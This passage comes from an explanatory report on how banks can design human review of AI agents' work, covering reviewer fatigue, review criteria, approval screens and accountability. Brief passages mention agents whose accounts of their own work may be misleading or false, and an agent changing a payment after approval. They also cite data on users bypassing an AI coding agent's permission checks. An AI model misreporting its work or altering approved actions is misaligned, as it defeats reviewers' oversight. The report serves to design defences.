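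However, reviewers' mistakes are usually related. If a fifth of the agent's errors look correct to everyone at the bank, perhaps because everyone had the same training, adding more reviewers from that bank won't catch those errors.

People may also check less carefully when they share the job, because the first reviewer expects the second to catch anything serious and the second assumes the first has read the file. If sharing the work lowered each person's detection rate from 75% to 50%, the pair would together catch 75% of errors, the same as one person working alone.

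Experiments suggest this danger is real. In simulated flights, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews did not make significantly fewer errors from automation bias than people working alone. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Dietlind Helene Cymek found that people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system checked it less than people who monitored it alone. Neither experiment involved bank staff, who may take a formal signature more seriously.

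A second approval also uses time that could go to an unread alert. In the example, the bank can do 200 reviews a day. When it reviews each of the 200 riskiest alerts once, reviewers catch 12 of the 16 errors in them. If it instead reviewed the top 100 twice, and those contained ten of the errors, reviewers would catch only about nine, even if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. The bank would catch more errors by having one person read each of the 200.

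A second approver makes most sense for a few very large or irreversible actions, and should answer a different question from the first. For a payment, one person could check that the agent followed the customer's instructions, and the other could check that the amount leaving the bank matches those instructions. For an alert, the second reviewer could start from the customer's transactions without reading the agent's explanation. If the agent writes that it found no match on a sanctions list, the first reviewer believes it, and the second relies on the first reviewer's note, then all three apparent checks depend on the agent's statement, which might be false.

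### Who answers for a missed error

The UK has one of the clearest systems for deciding who is responsible. Under its Senior Managers Regime, a bank must assign responsibility for important areas of its business to named executives, whom the regulators approve. Part V of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (*Performance of Regulated Activities*) lets a regulator act against a senior manager for misconduct if the bank broke a rule in an area the manager was responsible for, and the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

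A missed error counts as misconduct by the manager only if the bank broke a requirement and the regulator shows that the manager did too little to prevent the breach. Most other bank staff, including reviewers, have a separate duty to act with due skill, care and diligence. A reviewer who approved files without opening them could breach that duty.

The closest precedent comes from TSB's failed IT migration in 2018. The Bank of England's regulatory arm fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised a supplier during the migration. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million in fines. An executive who accepts an AI supplier's accuracy figures without testing them could be in a similar position.

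The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK firms treat their customers, said in November 2026 that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether they build or buy an AI system. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, adds that firms must show they understand how much autonomy their systems have and what controls those systems need.

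It is less clear how much a senior manager has to do. The law firm HCR Law asked whether a general understanding of an AI tool is enough, or whether the manager must also know its more complex features. A committee of MPs told the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance it expects, Regulation Tomorrow reports. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice covering governance and accountability, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

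The regime may also get harder to apply. According to Freshfields (2026), the Mills Review, an FCA report on AI in retail finance, concluded that the regime will come under increasing pressure as AI begins to act on behalf of firms and customers. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the regime itself to stay unchanged, with clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI.

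In the meantime, Addleshaw Goddard infers from past cases that senior managers must think carefully about what a new AI tool will be used for in their own area. For the alert agent, it seems reasonable to expect the executive to know how many alerts nobody reads and what share of errors reviewers catch, and to have acted on any warning about either.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even when that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

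One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led them to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Flexcube's warning had a similar flaw because it left out the amount, which was the most important fact.

A reviewer of alerts could easily end up in this position. If a closed alert turns out to have involved a crime, investigators can find the reviewer's name on the approval in seconds, but they will need much longer to establish that the agent left out the important transfers or that the reviewer had 40 files to finish that day.

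With the split of reviews in the previous section, about eight errors a day get through. Reviewers read and miss about four of them, and almost all of the other four are in alerts that nobody opened. It would be unfair to hold reviewers responsible for errors in unopened alerts, because those result from management's decisions about ranking and staffing.

Elish's argument does not excuse a reviewer who had the time and evidence to check a file but approved it unread. Safety investigators use a "substitution test" to tell such cases apart, judging whether a competent colleague in the same situation would have made the same mistake. A bank could do this by mixing the file into the queues of several other reviewers, with the same evidence and the same 12 minutes. If most of them also miss the error, the bank should fix the process instead of disciplining the reviewer.

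### Losing the skill to check

Former alert analysts make good reviewers because they used to do the work themselves, but they may get worse at that work after a few years of reading an agent's conclusions.

Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find them. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, and their task was fairly close to a reviewer's because it involved spotting something easy to miss. But the study was not a randomised trial, and a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

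A study of airline pilots suggests that mental skills, which reviewing alerts depends on almost entirely, fade before manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

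Junior staff, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers working with Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who let it write the code.

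None of these studies followed people checking an agent's work over several years, so nobody knows how quickly a bank's reviewers would get worse at it. Waiting to find out would be risky, because a bank that has stopped training investigators can't quickly replace them.

As a modest precaution, every reviewer could investigate one alert a week from scratch, without the agent. If that takes 90 minutes, ten reviewers would spend 15 hours a week on it, enough time for 75 of their 1,500 ordinary weekly reviews. Losing 5% of capacity seems reasonable. New staff should spend much longer, perhaps several months, investigating alerts themselves before they review the agent's investigations, even though the agent would be faster. Rotating reviewers through other investigative work could also help.

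### Roles in the example

The table assigns the roles for the bank with 1,000 alerts a day, assuming it keeps alert handling in the first line. A smaller bank could combine some roles, but the people who test the review should stay separate from the people who do it.

| Role | Who fills it | Main task | Can decide alone | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Ten former alert analysts | Read 200 high-risk and 60 random alerts a day, and spend 40 reviews on tests and second reviews | To reject any proposal by the agent | Care taken on the files they open |
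| Senior investigators | Two experienced investigators outside the ten | Take the doubtful cases | To reopen an alert or ask for more evidence | Decisions on cases passed to them |
| Reporting officer | Compliance officer with the legal authority to report | Decide whether to tell the authorities about a customer | To file a report | Reporting decisions |
| Agent's owner | Head of the alert unit | Set the agent's limits and have its faults fixed | To restrict the agent or switch it off | The agent's error rate, and reviewers' access and time |
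| Second-line testers | Compliance testing staff who do not handle alerts | Measure how many errors reviewers catch, and challenge the risk ranking | To report poor results to the board's risk committee | An honest measure of the review |
| Internal audit | Auditors with no part in the process | Check that the review happens as the bank describes it | To publish a critical finding within the bank | Independent assurance to the board |
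| Accountable executive | Senior manager responsible for financial crime | Fund enough reviewers and accept or reduce the remaining risk | To stop the agent altogether | The whole process, including alerts nobody reads |

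## Writing down what the reviewer checks

A reviewer who can reject an output still needs to know what would make it wrong. An instruction such as "confirm that the closure is appropriate" is of little use, because a reviewer can follow it by reading the agent's summary and agreeing. According to ezbob, which sells lending software, the FCA's Mills Review argues that a person in the loop is a control only if the firm can say what that person must do, what they see and when they can intervene. A bank can meet that test by giving reviewers questions they can answer from its records.

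### Five checks

A payment can be lawful, justified and correctly calculated, and still go to the wrong account. It therefore helps to check five aspects of each output separately, and to have software do the checks it can before a person sees the case.

| Check | What software does first | What the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Are the facts true to the source records? | Compares figures, names and dates with the records, and confirms that quotations appear in them | Whether the records themselves are believable |
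| Is anything material missing? | Lists linked accounts, earlier alerts and documents the agent never opened | Whether any of it changes the decision |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Very little | Whether the evidence fits the proposal better than the alternative |
| Does the output comply with policy and law? | Applies fixed limits and lists | How to apply rules that need judgement |
| Are the action's details right? | Compares the payee, amount, account and date with the instruction | Whether an odd instruction is genuine |

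If an output fails one of the software's checks, it should go back to the agent before it takes up a reviewer's time.

Some of the best evidence for written criteria comes from courts. A US court can grant a default judgment to a company that sues someone over a debt if that person does not respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 judgments granted by a Los Angeles court and found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment altogether. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, six had such a defect, but the court had rejected none.

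The researchers then gave law students similar cases and a list of seven legal requirements. Students working without AI rejected eight of the 11 cases with a defect of that kind. This result can't be attributed to the list alone, because the students had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's staff average about four.

A useful criterion names the record to open, the test to apply and what to do if the output fails. It should allow the answer "I cannot tell" as well as yes and no, and a question left blank should prevent approval. (In the court experiment, the website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied when time ran out, which would be a dangerous default in a bank.)

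Reviewers can disagree even when instructions are carefully worded. Research assistants using the researchers' written guidelines agreed in only 88% of cases on whether the date of the last payment met the requirement. A bank could give the same 30 files to two reviewers and rewrite any question they often answer differently.

### A worked alert closure

The customer in this invented alert is a catering company that paid in £48,000 of cash over three weeks in June. The agent proposes "close" and gives this rationale:

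> The deposits fit the customer's trade. The company caters for weddings and paid in £44,000 of cash in the same weeks last year. It then sent £46,500 to an equipment supplier, which matches an invoice on file. Neither company is on a sanctions list.

All the facts are correct, but the agent looked only at the account that raised the alert. The caterer's owner had opened an account at the same bank in May for a second company. The supplier sent £45,000 to that account two days after receiving the £46,500. The cash may have come back to the owner looking like business income.

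An example of a vague criterion is "Is the agent's explanation reasonable and supported by evidence?" A conscientious reviewer could open the invoice, look up last year's deposits and answer yes.

A specific criterion would be: "Look at every account that shares an owner, director, address or phone number with the customer. In the 30 days before and after the alerted transactions, did any of them exchange money with the customer or with anyone the customer paid? If so, explain the money's route or choose 'investigate'." A reviewer who answers this question will find the £45,000.

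The full sheet for this alert might look like the one below, with the 12 minutes divided among the five checks.

| Question | Where to look | Answer | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the deposits, last year's total and the invoice match the rationale? | Results of the software's comparison | Yes | 1 |
| Did any linked account deal with the customer or anyone it paid? | List of linked accounts and their transactions | Yes, £45,000 from the supplier | 4 |
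| Does the wedding trade explain where the money ended up? | Statements of both companies | No | 4 |
| Does policy allow closure when money may have returned to the same owner? | Alert policy | No, investigate | 2 |
| Does the decision cover the right customer and every transaction in the alert? | Alert record | Yes | 1 |

Software has to produce the list of linked accounts, because searching for them by hand could use up most of the reviewer's 12 minutes. The list should come straight from the bank's customer records, because an agent's description of its own work may be misleading.

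A Citigroup trading desk in London lost money in 2018 because its screen did not show that two orders belonged together. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's regulatory arm, describes a client who wanted to move 3.5 million shares to Citigroup from a competitor, which required a purchase and a matching sale. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, but did not see the rejected sale until after the day's closing auction. Buying without selling pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back.

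The weakness of specific criteria is that somebody has to think of them. The question about linked accounts would not help if the money had returned through another bank. Each time investigators find a missed error, the bank can add a question that would have exposed it. It should also remove questions that never change a decision, since reviewers given a sheet of 40 will soon tick the boxes without checking. One open question is worth keeping: "What is the agent assuming, and which record would show that it is wrong?"

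### Criteria for a credit paper and a customer letter

The same five checks work for other outputs, with different questions. The table gives short versions for a paper recommending a loan to a company and a letter telling a customer that the bank has rejected a complaint.

| Check | Credit paper | Customer letter |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Do revenue, debt and cash flow match the signed accounts, for the same year and currency? | Do the events and dates match the complaint file? |
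| Omissions | Does the paper include all the group's debts and guarantees, and any bad news since the accounts? | Does the letter answer every complaint, and explain how to appeal and by when? |
| Reasoning | Could the company still repay if its largest customer left? | Is the reason in the letter the real reason for the decision? |
| Rules | Does the paper list every exception to lending policy, and who approved it? | Does the letter reveal anything about another customer or a report to the authorities? |
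| Action | Do the borrower's legal name, the amount, the term and the security match the application? | Are the name, address, account and any refund right? |

A letter also has to be clear. The FCA's Consumer Duty rules refer to equipping customers to make "effective, timely and properly informed" decisions, according to the summary in *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). A reviewer can't easily judge whether a letter is properly informative, but can say whether the first paragraph tells the customer what the bank has decided and what to do next.

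Another FCA research note, *Money Talks* (2025), reports that language models seem to simplify financial concepts accurately, but that human experts are needed to test their outputs thoroughly. A simplified sentence can be easier to read because it has lost a condition, so the reviewer should compare it with the original terms.

### Judging before seeing the agent's proposal

A bank could have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's answer, so that they don't fill in the sheet to match it.

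Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two similar ones with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice, which named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some people saw the advice and its explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it.

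When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation immediately chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. The three designs that made people stop and think raised this to 27%. People without AI chose correctly 49% of the time, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a delay. They also did not improve accuracy overall. Across all questions, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with these designs and 56% with plain explanations. People did better with the designs when the AI was wrong, so they probably did slightly worse when it was right.

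That could be a problem for a bank whose agent is usually right. In the example, if reviewers read all 1,000 alerts, a gain of 19 percentage points on the 20 errors would help them catch about four more, but a loss of one point on the correct outputs would lead them to misjudge about ten more. Accepting those extra mistakes may still be worthwhile for closures, since a missed crime matters more than an unnecessary investigation, but it would make less sense for routine letters.

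Later experiments give mixed results:

- **Time.** In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote essays from a set of documents. Working alone before getting AI help paid off when they had enough time, but brought little benefit when they were rushed. People with AI from the start did best under time pressure and worse when there was time to think.
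- **Extra questions.** Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts, some containing deliberate errors. People who first answered questions about the plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered "what if" questions. But neither group did significantly better than people with no extra questions. After the researchers allowed for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions went with less accurate feedback than no questions at all.
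- **Disagreements.** ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in lending. A structured way of handling disagreements between people and an algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. The gains came from corrections in the disputed cases.

The lending experiment is the most encouraging for banks. It also indirectly supports having reviewers judge first, because they need a view of their own before they can disagree with the AI's. Ghosh and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on general prompts to think harder, including the open question suggested above. However, *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answers helped them spot flawed claims. A question that sends the reviewer to a particular record seems likely to work better than either kind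 of general prompt, though no study seems to have compared them directly.

In the example, judging first need not take much longer, because a proper review already includes forming an independent view. If recording that view adds a minute, each review takes 13 minutes and ten reviewers complete about 277 a day instead of 300. If the reviewers had to sign off all 1,000 at 3.6 minutes each, judging first would probably be a waste of time.

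Reviewers don't like being slowed down. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people tended to prefer and trust the designs they did worst with when the AI was wrong. A bank that chooses its review screen by asking reviewers which one they like could choose the wrong one.

### Explanations, quotations and confidence scores

Belton and colleagues, most of whom worked at the FCA, tested explanations of lending decisions on 8,860 UK adults. Each participant imagined being the applicant in five cases and accepted or challenged an algorithm's decision. When shown a simple list of the data available to the algorithm, 92% challenged a refusal based on a false record of debt collection, but only 51% challenged one that ignored the applicant's income of £280,000.

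Fuller explanations made it harder to notice the ignored income. When participants saw which factors the algorithm had used and how much each mattered, the share who challenged that refusal fell by 11 to 15 percentage points. When they also saw the exact rule, it fell by 20 points. Yet people with fuller explanations were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. The researchers suggest that participants may have checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense.

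Loan officers know much more about credit than these participants did, and the FCA does not seem to have studied bank staff reviewing an AI's lending decisions. But the pattern is a good reason to ask reviewers a separate question about omissions. It also suggests that reviewers should look for missing evidence before they read the agent's reasons.

Explanations are more useful when they help the reviewer find the evidence. In the court experiment, half of the 66 law students received an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the case files. Software had confirmed that each quotation appeared in the files, and students could open the page it came from. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and 26% faster. On three requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact, they made 47% to 62% fewer errors. They caught most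 of the wrong recommendations but accepted some.

The kind of help reviewers get also matters. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries neither saved time nor improved the work.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment on checking drafts, apparently with an AI model playing the reviewers. All 16 wrong figures that got through came from reviews in which the reviewer never looked up the relevant line in the source. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked it up, they corrected the figure. People are less consistent, but a bank could at least have its software disable "approve" until the reviewer has opened the main records.

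Showing the AI's confidence has a weaker record. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, one group saw a confidence percentage alongside the explanation whenever the AI was unsure, and did no better than people who saw only the explanation. *Is That Clear?* cites a finding that people rely less on an AI's answer when it expresses doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), but that helps only when the answer is wrong. A specific gap, such as "no invoice found for the payment of 14 June", is probably more useful than "82% confident", because it gives the reviewer something to check.

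### Keeping an approval request short

A long request invites skimming, and a short one can leave out the fact that matters. The case files in the court study averaged about 55 pages, so the assistant put a recommendation, a brief explanation and the key quotations on one screen, with the full pages a click away. A bank could use the same arrangement and put these items on the first screen:

- the exact action, including the payee, amount, account and date
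- the two or three facts on which the decision depends, each linked to its source
- anything the software found that counts against the proposal
- the questions the reviewer has to answer

Any short request can mislead the reviewer if the agent alone chooses what goes in it. In the catering case, a screen with only the agent's evidence would accurately show the deposits, last year's total and the invoice, but could leave out linked accounts and unusual transactions. The software should therefore add these itself, whether or not the agent mentions them. If the reviewer is meant to judge first, the software should hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has answered.

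The length of what the reviewer reads should also depend on the agent's output. A reviewer can approve a payment to a new payee from half a page if the instruction and the account details are side by side. A credit paper needs its accounts and forecasts, and cutting it to half a page would hide the assumptions the reviewer needs to question.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value in dollars. The system created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 companies.

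The trader did check the size, but only in one field, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the price of the index. A data feed had failed, and the system used a price of minus one, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up window then showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all together without scrolling down. The one warning about the basket's total value did not include the value. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found."

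The hard blocks removed 58 orders, worth $248 billion. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final window to confirm the remaining 291 orders. The window showed their total value, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

The trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later, after Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the sale starting, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

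Two monitoring teams did not catch the mistake in time. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. The other team's software filtered out most of the relevant alerts, and the team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader found the mistake by looking at a separate risk system, which showed a large and growing bet against European shares.

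A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London. Within two weeks of the error, London had a limit of $4 billion per basket.

### When to use a block, a warning or a question

The trader and the approver of Revlon's payment both had the right to stop their transactions, but their screens made it easy to continue. Banks can make the same mistake when they design screens for approving agents' work.

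A block prevents harm even when nobody is paying attention, but it also stops some correct actions. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged action is wrong, *d* the chance that a person heeds a warning about a wrong action, *H* the harm if it goes through and *B* the cost of stopping a correct one. A block is better than a warning if

*p* × (1 − *d*) × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

For instance, suppose 10% of payments flagged by some rule are wrong, people heed 40% of warnings about wrong payments, a wrong payment costs £20,000 and delaying a correct one costs £200. Warnings would then cost an average of £1,200 per flagged payment and blocking would cost £180, so the bank should block. If only 0.1% of flagged payments were wrong, warnings would cost £12 and blocking about £200, so a warning would be better.

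Blocking a $444 billion basket is easy to justify because it is almost certainly a mistake. The person who prepared the action should not be able to lift the block, but a bank can let someone else lift it after they check the action against the original instruction.

A **warning** suits an action that is usually right and that a person can judge at a glance. The system should show very few warnings at a time, with the most serious first, and list them separately from anything it has already blocked. Each warning should give the actual figure. "This basket is worth $444 billion and the limit is $100 million" would have been far more useful than 711 lines about individual companies. If missing data prevents a check from working, the system should hold the action, because nobody knows whether it would have passed.

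A **question** is useful when software can't settle a matter without the reviewer's knowledge. The reviewer shouldn't be able to answer it with a careless click. If the system had required the trader to type the intended value of the sale in dollars, it could have compared $58 million with the $444 billion it had calculated and stopped the order. Similarly, someone reviewing an agent's payment could enter the amount from the client's instruction rather than from the agent's summary.

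Asking reviewers questions is still useful after a bank has added blocks. Citigroup's $4 billion limit would still allow a $3 billion basket, about 50 times what the trader meant to sell. But reviewers who have to type an amount for every small payment will soon do it without thinking, so banks should save such questions for actions that could do serious harm.

### Approving the exact version that takes effect

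The Citigroup trader entered a basket of 349 orders, the final window showed 291, and 284 went ahead after further automatic checks. The changes reduced the damage in that case, but they show how an action can differ from what a person entered or approved.

The danger is greater with an agent that can go on working after the review. A reviewer might approve a £40,000 payment to a supplier. Five minutes later, the agent reads an email with new bank details, supposedly from the supplier, and updates the payment. If the approval is tied only to the payment's number and not to its details, the money goes to the new account under the reviewer's name, though the reviewer never saw that account number.

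Software can prevent this by calculating a digital fingerprint of the output when the reviewer approves it. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole output, so changing one digit of an account number produces a different code. Just before sending the payment, the payment system recalculates the code and blocks the payment if the two codes don't match. The agent then has to request a new approval, and the screen can highlight what has changed.

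The fingerprint should cover everything that takes effect, including a letter's attachments and the conditions of a loan. Reviewers should see the final letter, laid out as the customer will receive it, because even trivial changes the agent makes after approval would need to be approved again.

An output can also go out of date after a reviewer approves it. If a reviewer approves the closure of an alert on Monday and another £20,000 of cash arrives on Tuesday morning, the approval doesn't take that cash into account. The bank can set approvals to expire after a few hours, or cancel them when new transactions appear. It should also keep a copy of the evidence as the reviewer saw it, to help establish later whether the reviewer missed something or was never shown it.

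A reviewer who corrects the amount of a payment becomes its maker under the maker-checker rule, so a different person should approve the corrected version. A reviewer's edit to a letter about a routine matter can stand without a second person's approval, as long as the agent can't rewrite it afterwards.

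## Setting a workload that reviewers can sustain

In the example, a reviewer completes 30 proper reviews in six productive hours. That assumes the last review of the day is as careful as the first, which fatigue may prevent. People use the word "fatigue" for three different problems:

- **Falling attention.** Someone who watches for a rare event over a long period notices it less often.
- **Decision fatigue.** After many decisions, people choose worse, or fall back on the easiest or most cautious option.
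- **Approval fatigue.** Requests for approval arrive so often that people accept them by reflex.

Psychologists broadly agree that attention falls over time, disagree about decision fatigue and have barely begun to measure approval fatigue. Complacency is a separate problem, because even a rested reviewer can check too little when the agent is usually right.

### Watching for rare events

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. In a two-hour session, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. When they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their miss rate stayed close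 to its initial level.

In a 2008 review of later research, Joel Warm and colleagues concluded that this kind of watching is hard, stressful mental work, even though the person seems to be doing very little.

These findings apply most directly to a human-on-the-loop, such as an employee who watches a screen of the agent's payments for anything odd. A bank should not expect that person to stay attentive for a whole shift. Mackworth's figures are a poor guide to how quickly people who review alerts would tire, because their work is more varied, with new evidence and a decision to make in every file.

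### Credit officers at midday

The best evidence on decision fatigue in a bank is *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021), which analysed 26,501 decisions by 30 credit officers at a large bank in March 2016. The decisions were on companies' requests for easier loan terms, usually made because the companies were struggling to pay. Each officer decided an average of 46 requests a day, and as many as 134. About 40% of requests were approved.

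A typical request's chance of approval fell from 36% before 11 a.m. to about 32% between noon and 2 p.m. It was back near its morning level between 3 and 5 p.m., then dropped again.

Baer and Schnall estimated that the officers would have approved 569 more requests if they had decided all of them as they did before 11 a.m. Customers would then have repaid about 32 more loans, worth $509,023, or roughly 30% of the 30 officers' combined monthly pay.

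The evidence for the midday dip is stronger than the evidence for the dollar figure. The bank's software assigned requests more or less at random, and repayment rates hardly varied with the time of the decision, so the midday requests were probably no worse than the others. But the dollar figure is based on the assumption that approval made customers more likely to repay. Officers may instead have approved customers who seemed likely to repay for reasons missing from the data. The bank also didn't record when officers took breaks, so the study can't show that rest caused the afternoon recovery.

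The credit officers became stricter when they were presumably tired, because rejection was the usual and easier answer. When reviewing an agent's work, the easier answer is generally to accept the proposal. If fatigue pushes people towards the easier answer, it would make the credit officers too cautious and the agent's reviewers too lenient.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

Decision fatigue became widely known through a study of Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger et al., 2011) reported that the share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break.

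Critics soon pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for this. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, offered another explanation. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge who wanted to finish before lunch might avoid starting a case that looked long, which would leave mostly short, unfavourable cases for the end of the session.

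Glöckner simulated a judge who planned this way but never got tired. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavourable cases would still fit into the session, compared with 12% of the favourable ones. The simulation produced a decline in approvals much like the one in the real data. This is a good reason to doubt that fatigue alone could reduce approvals from 65% to almost nothing. But it doesn't prove that the real judges were immune to fatigue, and Danziger and colleagues said the judges did not know the details of the next case.

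Large replications have also found little support for the theory behind the study, ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited supply that people use up. Glöckner cites a test by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants that found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Dang (2016), in *Commentary: A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the laboratories had used a weak version of the tiring task, because participants did not first form a habit that they then had to resist. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) reports a later test, which used two different procedures in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people and found an effect of 0.06, again not significant.

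These were short laboratory tasks, and a full day of difficult files may be more tiring. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied real work in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, and published their hypotheses and methods before the analysis. Nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line rated how urgently callers needed care. For part of the afternoon, nurses near the end of the morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just started, and calls reached both groups more or less at random. The researchers compared the two groups, and also compared calls just before and just after breaks.

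The researchers expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings and to choose their own most common rating more often. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue made no difference than if it had the expected effect. The study didn't check whether the ratings were right, so it doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy.

In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to about 15% of callers at 8 a.m. and 21% at midnight. People who call at midnight are probably more ill, so time of day can be a misleading guide to fatigue. Baer and Schnall's study is less vulnerable to this problem because of the way the bank assigned requests.

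*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 386,924 financial forecasts, in which analysts became less accurate and relied more on shortcuts, such as following other analysts, as they issued more forecasts in a day.

A bank can therefore reasonably expect some decline in judgement on some kinds of work, but it can't rely on a general rule that judgement collapses after a certain number of decisions, or that lunch restores it. To look for a decline among its own reviewers, it could stagger their starting times and assign alerts at random, then compare people who have just started with people who have worked for five hours, at the same time of day.

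### Approving by reflex

The best data on approval fatigue comes from software developers who use AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to need users' permission before it ran most commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these permission requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

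Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although the people who got through 50 requests may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even early on, when testers were unlikely to be tired, about 83% of them approved the command, so a bank might gain very little by giving reviewers more rest without changing the kind of request they review.

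The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a bank's reviewer. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve dangerous requests at a very high rate, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to banks.

When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole piece of work instead of a single command, users rejected 39% of the plans. Some users may have rejected safe plans because they disliked them. Still, people seem to engage more with requests that come less often and give them something to think about.

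People also respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for the most powerful type of command. A bank can disable these options, but it can't stop reviewers from clicking "approve" every time.

Tony Garcia, who runs technology and security at the financial infrastructure company Infineo, sees the same risk among its staff. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Garcia describes AI systems that produce dozens of code changes a day, until someone approves a batch just to get through it. Garcia expects overwhelmed reviewers to be a bigger threat to ordinary organisations than agents that deliberately manipulate people.

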